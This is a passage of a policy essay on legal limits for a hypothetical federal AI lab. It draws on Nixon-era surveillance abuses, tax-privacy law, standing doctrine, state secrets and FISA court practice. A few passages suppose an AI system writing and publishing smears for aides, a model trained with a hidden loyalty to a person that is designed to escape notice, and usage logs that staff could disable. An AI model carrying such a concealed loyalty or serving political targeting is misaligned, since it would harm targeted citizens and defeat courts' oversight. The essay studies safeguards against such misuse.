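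Hoover was probably more worried about exposure than about the law, since his own agents had committed burglaries for years. He was also hard to fire, though no law protected his job. He had run the bureau since 1924, and a deputy, William Sullivan, feared that Hoover would use the records of the 17 wiretaps to pressure Nixon into keeping him. That leverage blocked a bad plan, but it could also have protected a director who was abusing the office.

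Nixon's staff then bypassed the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover. In 1971 they set up a secret White House unit, the "Plumbers", whose members burgled the office of the psychiatrist of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Two of the members, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, later organised the Watergate burglary.

### COINTELPRO and Operation CHAOS

Two older programmes continued with much less resistance. COINTELPRO, which the FBI began in 1956, tried to disrupt political groups as well as watch them, for example by sending anonymous letters to break up friendships and marriages. Agents carried out more than 2,000 such operations. The Church Committee found that they also obtained targets' tax returns to prompt audits, and that the IRS never required them to state a specific purpose. Hoover ended the programme in April 1971, weeks after burglars stole files from an FBI office in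 Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers.

The CIA began Operation CHAOS in 1967, when Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The agency built about 10,000 files on American citizens and groups and indexed 300,000 names, according to the Church Committee. The programme lasted until 1974, even though the CIA's governing statute bars it from police and internal-security functions.

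The CIA sometimes respected that limit. In 1969 it refused Haldeman and Ehrlichman's request to follow the president's brother, Donald Nixon, whose contacts in Las Vegas worried them. The Secret Service later tapped his telephone instead. The CIA's leaders could apply the statute to one request and ignore it for another because nobody outside the agency was checking.

### The CIA and the Watergate investigation

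On June 17, 1972, police caught five men burgling the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building, after a guard noticed tape on a door lock. The FBI began tracing the burglars' money towards Nixon's campaign. On June 23 Nixon approved Haldeman's proposal to have the CIA ask the FBI to hold off. Haldeman and Ehrlichman gave the instruction to the CIA's director, Richard Helms, and his deputy, Vernon Walters. Walters told the FBI's acting director, Patrick Gray, that inquiries in Mexico might expose CIA operations, and Gray postponed two interviews.

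The delay lasted about two weeks. Dean asked Vernon Walters whether the CIA would pay the burglars' bail and salaries, and Walters refused. Gray then wanted the CIA's request in writing, and on July 6 Walters told him that the agency had no reason to stop the investigation. Nixon had appointed both Gray and Walters, and both complied at first. They stopped complying when the White House wanted more from them and they would have had to go on record.

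### How much of it was law

Statutes rarely stopped an aide's order at the time it was given. Huston knew that burglary was illegal and recommended it anyway. Officials who refused usually did so because they feared exposure, and they refused quietly. The law mattered much more once the facts were public, because it let investigators issue subpoenas and prosecutors bring charges.

The facts came out partly by luck. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, whom Nixon had passed over for director, secretly helped the *Washington Post*. In July 1973 a former White House aide told senators that Nixon recorded his conversations. When the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, demanded tapes, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox the same evening.

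Nixon had used his power over his officials to remove the first prosecutor, but the public outcry forced him to accept another, Leon Jaworski. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes. The White House released the recording of June 23, 1972, on August 5, and Nixon resigned four days later.

Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, which made a serious investigation much more likely. The inquiry still had wide support, and the House authorised it by 410 votes to 4. The Associated Press' *The articles of impeachment against Nixon* gives the committee's vote on the first charge as 27 to 11, so six of its 17 Republicans joined the Democrats. Opposition control was not a reliable safeguard, though, since the subcommittee that had berated the IRS for not scrutinising activists enough was part of a Democratic Senate.

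### The reforms that followed

Some of the reforms below were direct responses to Nixon, while others addressed older weaknesses that the investigations had made hard to ignore.

| Abuse or weakness | Reform |
|---|---|
| White House and FBI access to tax returns | Tax Reform Act of 1976, which tightened confidentiality |
| Wiretaps without a judge's approval | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special court |
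| COINTELPRO | Attorney general's guidelines for FBI investigations, 1976 |
| CHAOS and other secret programmes | Permanent intelligence committees in the Senate (1976) and House (1977) |
| Nixon's refusal to spend appropriated money | Impoundment Control Act of 1974 |
| Weak auditing inside agencies | Inspector General Act of 1978 |
| White House requests for audits of opponents | A criminal ban on such requests, 1998 |

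The tax reform matters most for a lab that could search government records. Under section 6103 of the tax code, tax returns and nearly everything else the IRS holds about a taxpayer, including name and address, are confidential. No federal employee may disclose this information unless an exception applies.

Investigators of crimes unrelated to tax need a federal judge's order to get what a taxpayer filed. The judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime. A written request is enough for an address or for information that the IRS got from other sources. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law that authorizes the investigation and the specific reason for asking. Only officials working directly on the case may use the information the IRS provides in response.

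A president can still obtain a named person's tax return, but must personally sign the request, state the reason and report it to Congress's joint tax committee. Haldeman's oral request for the Wallace report would not have met these requirements.

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people under criminal investigation for ignoring deportation orders. The IRS manual had treated requests for addresses alone as invalid. Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). Immigrant groups sued, and in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026) a federal appeals court held that at least one group probably had standing (a concrete injury that a court could remedy) because some of its members faced deportation. But the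 court found the groups unlikely to win because the statute allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request.

The agencies' actual practice did worse in court. ICE asked the IRS about as many as 1.28 million people, and the IRS accepted requests with any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* (Thomson Reuters) recounts a judge's remark that "Don't Care 12345" would have worked. That judge blocked the sharing in November 2025, in a separate lawsuit. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS had handed over 47,289 records by then. The appeals court upheld the block on September 8, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

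The address sharing served a policy rather than a personal or partisan purpose, but it is a close real-world test of whether section 6103 can limit automated searching. The statute was clear and the challengers eventually won, though too late for the people whose addresses ICE already had. They could also sue early because newspapers had reported the plan before the sharing began.

Nobody would get that warning if the search of sixty opponents were secret, although section 6103 would forbid using their tax returns. Section 6103 would do less to stop an aide who picks a neutral-sounding audit criterion because it catches critics, since IRS staff may use returns to decide whom to audit.

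### Which human obstacles AI would remove

Lack of staff protected many of Nixon's targets. The Special Service Staff checked about 5,000 taxpayers in four years. At that pace, checking Dean's 575 names would have taken more than five months, but he brought the list to Walters only eight weeks before the election. The IRS had a separate intelligence index of 465,442 people and groups, which accumulated so much irrelevant material that the agency abandoned it in 1975. An AI system could sort through such an index quickly and would be less likely to make mistakes such as confusing an activist's wife with a stranger.

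Walters could refuse because the White House needed his employees to carry out the audits, but an aide with a login to a federal AI lab's copy of the tax records would not need those employees. Ehrlichman also asked Herbert Kalmbach, Nixon's personal lawyer, to plant a story about O'Brien's taxes with a Las Vegas newspaperman. Kalmbach refused, but an AI system could write and publish such a story itself.

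Rivalry between agencies would also matter less. Hoover guarded the FBI's reputation, and Gray wanted the CIA's request in writing. If one AI system did the work of both the FBI and the CIA, the White House would have no second agency to persuade.

Courts, Congress and the press would remain, but in Nixon's time they depended on people who testified, leaked or kept files. Of the evidence against Nixon, the tapes have the closest equivalent at an AI lab, where a usage log could capture every instruction and be far more complete than recordings from hidden microphones. One of Nixon's tapes had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes, so the log would have to be one that the president's staff could not switch off or erase.

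## Statutory limits that a court can enforce

A usage log would preserve evidence of an improper order, but a judge can act on that evidence only when someone sues and a statute supplies a rule to apply. An enforceable mandate is a statutory limit that courts can use in this way. It has four parts: a clear duty or ban, an official it binds, a person with a right to sue, and a remedy the court can order.

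### Wording the ban

Suppose the lab's statute told its director only to "use the system in the public interest". If a senator on the list of sixty sued, the director could answer that the public has an interest in catching criminals, and the judge would have no standard for rejecting that answer. The Supreme Court considered similarly broad wording in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where a statute let the CIA's director fire employees when the director thought it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Court held that judges could not review whether a dismissal met that test, though the employee could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution.

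A more usable clause would ban any query that selects a person by party, candidacy or political speech. If the log shows that an aide told the system to check the tax returns of everyone who criticised the president online, a judge can compare the query with the ban, find a violation and order the lab to delete the results.

Even this clause might not cover the search of sixty opponents' records, because the White House supplies the names without saying how it chose them. Congress could also ban searches of any named person's records unless an official has first written down facts that point to a specific offence. The judge would then check whether the written grounds exist and predate the search. An official could write boilerplate or lie, but a plaintiff can disprove a false statement more easily than prove a hidden motive.

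Both bans would need exceptions. Investigators of illegal campaign donations have to search by candidacy, and the Secret Service has to read political speech that threatens a president's life. An evasive official could cite either exception. The Privacy Act of 1974 already forbids agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it exempts records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The White House would describe the search of sixty opponents in similar terms. An AI lab's statute would do better to list the offences that justify an exception.

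### Learning of the search

People cannot sue over a search they don't know about. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the National Security Agency collects the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. The FBI can read the Americans' side of these exchanges without a warrant, and the Americans have very few ways of finding out, as Techdirt noted in June 2026.

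The rules for ordinary criminal wiretaps are better because they require a judge to ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after the tap ends, unless there is good cause for delay. Congress could require the same notice from an AI lab. The lab might run millions of queries a day, so the requirement would have to cover only those that give an official an identifiable person's file.

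A duty to give notice depends on officials carrying it out. In 2012 the government's lawyers assured the Supreme Court that defendants would be able to challenge Section 702 evidence because prosecutors had to tell them about it. Prosecutors had not been telling them, and the first notice went out in October 2013, months after the Court had ruled for the government. The lab's software could instead generate notices from the usage log and send them to a court clerk for delivery. That would take the task away from the people with something to hide, although an aide who could switch off the log could also stop the notices.

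### Showing harm

The lawyers gave that assurance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court case that is also the main obstacle to lawsuits by people who only suspect a search. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702. The Court held, five to four, that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. Some had paid to fly abroad and meet contacts in person instead of telephoning, but the majority said people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not "certainly impending".

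A senator who had received a notice would overcome the standing problem in *Clapper*. Congress can also grant a right to sue, but the person suing must still have a real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this error, because the bureau had sent only those people's reports to other businesses.

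An official who reads a senator's messages commits something like an ordinary invasion of privacy, which courts have long treated as an injury. It is less clear whether an AI system causes concrete harm by scanning someone's file and showing it to nobody. Suits over DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025, have raised the related question of whether officials harm people merely by gaining access to a database that contains their records. A judge allowed a Privacy Act suit over personnel records to proceed, according to EFF, a digital-rights group representing the two unions that sued. In another case, the federal appeals court in Richmond doubted that access alone causes harm.

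O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should let people sue for money damages when the government uses AI to violate their rights. The Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing such claims directly under the Constitution, so a statute would have to create the right to sue. The statute would also need to set the amount. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), one agency had told another that a pilot had HIV. The pilot could recover nothing for his distress because the Court read "actual damages" in the Privacy Act to mean financial loss.

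The tax code avoids this problem by setting a minimum of $1,000 for each unlawful inspection or disclosure of a return. At that rate, unlawfully inspecting one return for each of the sixty opponents would cost $60,000. The Treasury would pay, since presidents are immune from civil damages for their official acts. For the 47,289 records that the IRS gave ICE, the total would be about $47 million. Fixed damages therefore deter mass searches much better than searches of a few political opponents, and Congress would need to set a far higher minimum to deter the latter.

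### Secret evidence

Once a suit is under way, the government may refuse to produce the usage log. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The judge dismisses the case if it cannot go on without that evidence.

The leading precedent is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without looking at the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

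Congress has since given judges a procedure for examining secret surveillance files in private to decide whether the surveillance was legal. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), Muslims in California alleged that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion, and argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because the statute does not mention the privilege.

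A statute for an AI lab should expressly mention the state secrets privilege. It could direct the judge to read the log in private and give the plaintiff's lawyers a summary. If the government still withheld the log, the judge would presume that it supported the plaintiff. The government already faces a similar choice in criminal trials, where a judge may dismiss charges if prosecutors refuse to disclose classified evidence that the defence needs. But the government maintains that the privilege rests partly on the Constitution and might argue that Congress cannot override it. Judges are also reluctant to contradict a cabinet secretary about national security, even in private.

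### Suing over what a president did

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under that act. Massachusetts had lost a House seat because of how census officials counted federal employees overseas. It could not use the act to challenge the result, because the president took the final step. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, the Court refused to review the closure of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia, reasoning that when a statute leaves a choice to the president, courts cannot review how the president makes it.

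Congress should place duties on the lab's director. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* recommends something similar for the civil service, where Congress could move powers from the president to an agency so that courts can more easily review how those powers are used.

A president can still step in personally. In May 2025 Harvard won a temporary order against the Department of Homeland Security, which had tried to stop the university from enrolling foreign students. Trump then signed a proclamation barring those students from entering the country. A judge blocked that too, using the courts' older power to stop unlawful executive acts even when no statute provides for a suit. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* traces this power and explains that such an order must probably bind the officials who carry out the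 president's decision, because the Supreme Court has strongly indicated that judges may not directly restrain a president. In the 1952 steel seizure case, for example, the order bound the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer.

Such an injunction also stays in force if the president fires the director it names, because the federal court rules automatically make the new director a party to the suit in place of the old one. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not change this. The statute would still have to cover a White House aide who has a login. It could do so by binding "any person" who uses the system and making the director responsible for controlling access.

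If Congress did not include a right to sue, a plaintiff might have to rely on the older power alone, which is narrow when the complaint is that an agency exceeded a statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to let Texas use that power to challenge a licence for storing nuclear waste. A plaintiff must show that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, such as a ban on political queries. A duty to serve the public interest is not specific enough.

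Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) cites at least two experts who think the ruling may also limit challenges to presidential acts. According to Lawfare, courts will probably remain more open to challenges when the president acts personally or the claim is constitutional. An express right to sue the director would avoid most of this dispute.

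### What a judge can order, and when

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone in the country. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give complete relief to the people who sued. A senator who won such an order could stop the lab from searching the senator's own records, but the other 59 people would have to sue too or join a class action. The ruling interpreted a 1789 statute, so Congress could probably authorise broader orders in cases about the lab. Sometimes a narrow order would be enough, because withdrawing a biased audit rule protects everyone the rule would have affected.

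A judge also needs time to act. In March 2025 a judge in Washington called an emergency hearing within hours of learning that the government meant to deport Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, but two planes took off during a break in the hearing. An AI system could finish the search of sixty opponents in less time than that, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such speed may leave injured people with remedies only after the harm is done.

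Congress can require courts to hear these cases within days, but delaying the use of the results would help more. For example, the lab could hold any file on a named person for two weeks while a court clerk sent the notice, and prosecutors could not use anything they obtained sooner. The statute would need an exception for emergencies such as kidnappings, and a president might claim an emergency. The delay also would not stop an aide from reading the results on a screen and calling a reporter.

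### Proving why prosecutors chose someone

If prosecutors charge one of the sixty, the defendant can argue that they did so for political reasons. Robert Jackson, who later wrote the *Youngstown* framework, warned prosecutors about this as attorney general in 1940. He said their most dangerous power was to pick people they thought they should get, "rather than pick cases that need to be prosecuted".

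A defendant who claims selective prosecution must show that the government did not prosecute similar people who lacked the trait or opinion at issue. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing crack cocaine charges pointed out that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases their public defender's office closed in one year. The Court held that this did not even entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. Defendants usually need those files to find such people.

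A claim of vindictive prosecution is slightly different. The defendant argues that prosecutors were punishing him for using a legal right, such as the right to sue. Kilmar Abrego Garcia won on this ground in 2026, with evidence that few defendants could expect to have.

The government deported Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in March 2025 because of what it called an "administrative error". He sued on March 24. On April 1 investigators closed their file on him from a 2022 traffic stop. On April 10 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to facilitate his return. A week later the investigators reopened the file, and on May 21 prosecutors charged him with transporting migrants illegally. A senior prosecutor in Nashville had advised against the charges and resigned the day they were filed. Emails showed that an aide to Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, had closely supervised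 the case and called it a "top priority". Blanche said on television that the investigation had begun after a judge questioned the deportation.

In *United States v. Abrego Garcia* (2026), Judge Waverly Crenshaw dismissed the charges a year and a day after the indictment. He relied on a presumption of vindictiveness, which the timing and Blanche's statements had raised and the government had failed to rebut. He did not find actual vindictiveness, even with all this evidence. In August the Justice Department asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump DOJ accuses Obama judge of ‘Monday-morning quarterbacking’*.

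At an AI lab, an order might come in one telephone call instead of a trail of emails, so the usage log would matter more. Congress could write the presumption into the lab's statute, so that if the log showed a banned search of the defendant's records before the charges, prosecutors would have to prove that they would have brought the case anyway. Crenshaw required that new evidence be something the government could not have found earlier with reasonable effort. By that standard, an offence that an AI system found in old tax returns would not count as new evidence. But the appeals court might reject the standard, and prosecutors could hide the lab's role by obtaining the same facts again through a subpoena.

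The claim does not depend on whether the defendant is innocent. Crenshaw noted that people who face vindictive charges have often committed the offence, and a thorough search of sixty people's lives would find real offences. Judges would then have to free guilty people because of how the government found them, which many voters would resent.

Several other politically charged prosecutions have failed on easier grounds. In November 2025 a judge dismissed charges against James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, because the prosecutor who brought them held the post unlawfully. Gurulé (2025) explained in *Trump enemies, James Comey and Letitia James charges dismissed* that the dismissal left new charges possible. A year later a magistrate judge threw out a case against two former FBI officials after about two weeks. NPR's *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,'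 tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026) reported that the judge found the investigation rushed and full of errors. An AI system that checked its work might make fewer errors.

### When courts held a president to a statute

Despite these barriers, presidents sometimes lose in court. The clearest recent example is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued in two cases, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three that the law does not authorise any tariffs.

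The plaintiffs had advantages that people on a secret list would lack. Trump had announced the tariffs publicly, and importers could prove their injury with their customs bills. The government also conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to show that the statute granted it. The government would not make that concession about a lab that did intelligence work.

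The victory was slow and incomplete. The government had collected more than $130 billion under the unlawful tariffs, and it imposed new ones under another statute within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The second statute caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling still reduced Trump's power to impose tariffs.

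The Supreme Court dismissed the case brought by two of the businesses because Congress had assigned tariff disputes to a specialised trade court and they had sued in a different one. The Supreme Court decided the issue in the other case. Congress could avoid such delays by naming the court that hears suits about the lab.

Courts have also enforced conditions on other presidential powers. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois because he had probably not met the requirements of the statute he relied on. Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because the president had skipped the required notice and hearing. The justices did not decide whether the accusation against her justified her removal, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Judges can decide whether an official followed a procedure more easily than why a president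 acted, so a requirement to put the grounds for a search in writing would be easier to enforce than a rule about the president's motives.

A court can rule that an act was illegal without undoing it, and the ruling can take more than a year. In 2025 a judge found that Trump had unlawfully fired several inspectors general but did not reinstate them. The prosecutor Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, waited 15 months for a ruling in October 2026 that the administration had fired her illegally (Carter, 2026, *Judge rules Maurene Comey's firing by Trump admin was illegal*).

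### Whether officials obey

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026), an Associated Press review of the Trump administration's first 15 months, reports that judges found violations of court orders in at least 31 lawsuits over policies such as layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. That was about one in eight of the suits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Judges also found more than 250 lapses in individual immigration cases. Scholars and former judges could recall only a few violations over the full terms of other recent presidents.

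An earlier Washington Post count, which measured accusations, looks worse. According to The Independent's *What order?*, the Post found that officials had allegedly resisted a ruling in 57 of 165 cases, for example by delaying or making misleading statements.

The White House says that it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. The record offers some support, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. But a court order binds the government until a higher court lifts it. An official who ignores an order for two months gets to use a forbidden power during that time, even if the government later wins. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the suits.

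Judges have had some success by summoning officials to testify. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the head of ICE to appear and explain why the agency had not obeyed an order about one detainee. ICE released the detainee, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. Schiltz and his colleagues also compiled a list of orders that ICE had violated. Just Security concludes that calling witnesses forces compliance. But it does not prevent further violations. In New Jersey, a judge found that orders not to move detainees out of the district had been violated 17 times since December 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

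The stronger penalty is contempt of court. A judge can fine or jail an official until they obey, but the marshals who would make the arrest work for the Justice Department. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, though probably not civil contempt, which is meant to compel obedience.

Compliance with a court order would be harder to check at an AI lab than in a detention case. A judge can find out whether a detainee has gone home, but an official who swears that the lab has deleted files may have kept a copy. The statute could let the court appoint a technical expert to inspect the lab's logs and storage. The expert could also hold one of the keys needed to run a disputed search, which would make it harder for the lab to run the search against the judge's orders.

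### The test cases in court

The closest real parallel to the search of sixty opponents began in November 2025, when Federal Housing Finance Agency director Bill Pulte referred Representative Eric Swalwell, a Democratic critic of Trump, to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Pulte had made several such referrals of Trump's critics, according to CBS News' *Rep. Eric Swalwell sues housing official who's made multiple criminal referrals*. The attempt to remove Lisa Cook had also begun with a letter from Pulte.

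Swalwell sued within two weeks, accusing Pulte of misusing private mortgage records and punishing political speech. The docket summary in *Swalwell v. Pulte* (Abufarha, 2025) shows that the parties agreed to end the case in March 2026, before the government had to answer the complaint, so no judge ruled on either claim. In June Trump named Pulte acting director of national intelligence.

Swalwell at least knew about the referral and who had made it, but under current law the sixty people might never learn of a secret search. Those who were not charged would have no case to bring, and those who were could raise the issue at trial but would probably fail to meet the *Armstrong* standard without the log.

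Under a well-drafted statute, by contrast, the senator would learn of the search from the clerk's notice and sue the director. The notice would also establish standing. If the government called the search counterintelligence, the judge would read the log in private and find sixty names with no written grounds. The judge could then order the lab to delete the files, bar prosecutors from using them and award damages. These remedies would probably prevent most convictions, but the case might take months, and by then the White House could have leaked the most embarrassing findings. The whole process also depends on the log being intact.

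The neutral-looking audit rule would be much harder to challenge, because it would not mention politics and the 500 organisations would receive ordinary audit letters. A split of 450 to 50 is far too lopsided to be chance when the field is evenly divided, but the government could say that critics happen to have more out-of-state donors, so the rule selects more of them.

In 2013, an audit gave conservative groups evidence that IRS staff had picked out applications for tax exemption by terms such as "Tea Party". A later audit found that the agency had used left-wing terms too. When conservative groups sued, the IRS cited taxpayer confidentiality and resisted giving their lawyers its lists of applicants until an appeals court ordered it to comply in 2016. It apologised and settled in 2017. The statute governing an AI lab could spare plaintiffs some of that fight by requiring the lab to save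 every rejected audit rule and its predicted targets.

Courts would be most useful against the party campaign, because voters would see the messages, rival candidates could show an injury, and a judge would have several weeks to act. In January 2026 the Supreme Court let a congressman challenge the rules for counting ballots in his own election, which suggests it takes candidates' interests seriously. After *CASA*, though, an order protecting one candidate might stop the messages in only one of the thirty districts.

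A ban on hidden loyalties would be easy to write, since Congress could forbid anyone to train a federal model to favour a person over the law. Finding a plaintiff would be harder. Probably nobody would have standing until the model harmed someone, and the victim would then have to trace the harm to a disposition that the model's makers had designed to escape notice.

Securities law already lets investors sue someone who traded the same shares at the same time on inside information, and a 2012 statute confirms that the ban on insider trading covers federal officials. But investors harmed by the private trade would not know that the aide saw the forecasts early. Congress could let an employee who did know sue the trader on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. However, the Justice Department, whose head works for the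 president, can usually have suits under that act dismissed.

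## Requiring a judge's approval before sensitive uses

Under judicial pre-approval, the government must get a judge's authorisation before a use begins, as with a warrant to search a house. This avoids the delay of a later lawsuit, and it works even when the use is secret, because the target doesn't need to know about it.

*Trump v. Slaughter* left the life tenure of ordinary federal judges alone, so the president can't fire the judge either.

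The closest existing model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve wiretaps and searches aimed at spies and terrorists. The chief justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts.

### How an application works

Suppose the FBI wants to tap the phone of someone in the United States whom it suspects of spying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out most of what the law requires:

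1. An agent swears to the facts. The application identifies the target, explains why the agent believes that the target works for a foreign power and uses this phone, and describes the information sought. It also says how long the tap will last and how the government will limit what it keeps about Americans.
2. A senior official, often the FBI director, certifies the application, and the attorney general approves it.
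3. Government lawyers send the court a draft at least seven days before they want a ruling, and the judge can ask questions. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, gave examples that Swift (2026) reported in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*. How does the government know that the target will use this computer, and not his wife? How does it know that a contact wasn't innocent?
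4. The judge hears only the government's side and decides whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in specific facts, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.
5. Each year the Justice Department reports the totals to Congress, and the courts' administrative office publishes its own count.

### What a low refusal rate shows

The court received 257 draft applications for wiretaps or searches in 2025, according to a Department of Justice (2026) report to Congress. It granted 157 of them as drafted, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. The government then filed 254 final applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250, eight of them with modifications.

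Judges changed or refused 39% of the drafts, but the final refusal rate is near zero because government lawyers revise or withdraw weak applications once a judge has questioned them. Critics who call the court a rubber stamp can cite the final rate, and defenders can cite the 39%, but the final rate leaves out most of the court's influence.

The same difference probably explains much of an apparent rise in the court's refusals. The Washington Times (2018) reported 26 full and 50 partial refusals in 2017, compared with 21 in the previous four decades. The 2017 figures came from the courts' administrative office, which counts drafts.

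Neither count shows whether the facts in the applications were true. Officials would win approval nearly every time if they were careful, or if they were careless and the judge had no way to check what they wrote. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the applications with the FBI's own files.

### The Carter Page applications

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, made that comparison for one politically sensitive target, Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI was investigating whether people in the campaign were working with Russia. In August 2016, FBI lawyers thought it was a "close call" whether they had probable cause to wiretap Page. They went ahead in September, after investigators received reports about him from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. A Justice Department lawyer had warned that someone connected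 to a rival campaign might have hired Steele.

The court approved the first application and three renewals. In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2019), the inspector general told the Senate that the first application contained seven significant errors or omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last renewal. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI reason to doubt the reports, but all three renewals left this out. The applications also did not mention that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including one whom the FBI cited as grounds for suspicion.

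Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, but they gave him no good explanation for the errors. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's work with the other agency. Horowitz didn't speculate about whether an accurate application would have failed.

Page could easily have corrected the record about the other agency, but nobody represented him in the proceeding. With an ordinary search warrant, a defendant may get to challenge the application at trial. Horowitz noted that surveillance-court orders had never been challenged that way. Prosecutors never charged Page with anything, so he had no trial at which to do it.

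Horowitz's office next sampled 29 other FBI applications and found problems with every one, as Axios reported in *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). That points to carelessness more than partisanship, but an official who wanted to deceive the court could exploit the same weakness.

Suing afterwards brought Page mixed results. The Trump administration settled his claims against the government for $1.25 million in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines ex-Trump campaign aide Carter Page's effort to revive lawsuit*. The government might have offered less to a target who had not worked for the president's campaign. Lower courts threw out Page's claims against James Comey and other former officials, partly because he had not sued the people who carried out the surveillance. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal,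 as Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court won’t revive ex-Trump aide’s suit over secret surveillance*.

A court that reviews sensitive uses of an AI lab should hear arguments against the government's applications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can already appoint an outside lawyer to advise it, and the courts' administrative office publishes the number of appointments. For the lab, Congress could require a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against every application that names an American, and give that lawyer access to the government's file. This would slow approvals, but few searches of old records are urgent.

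### Section 702 and the searches no judge sees

Section 702, the programme that collects foreigners' messages, uses a weaker form of pre-approval. Once a year the court approves general rules, and analysts then choose the targets themselves. The programme had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

The FBI does not need a court order to search messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name. It ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for campaign donors, journalists and members of Congress, according to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The bureau's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

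Those counts are incomplete. One FBI tool let users pick a case file from a drop-down menu and see the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The FBI switched it off after the Justice Department found that the tool, which appeared to filter earlier results, was running new searches of the raw data. *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to other filtering tools at several agencies. The government missed the September 13 deadline to declassify the court's opinion, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

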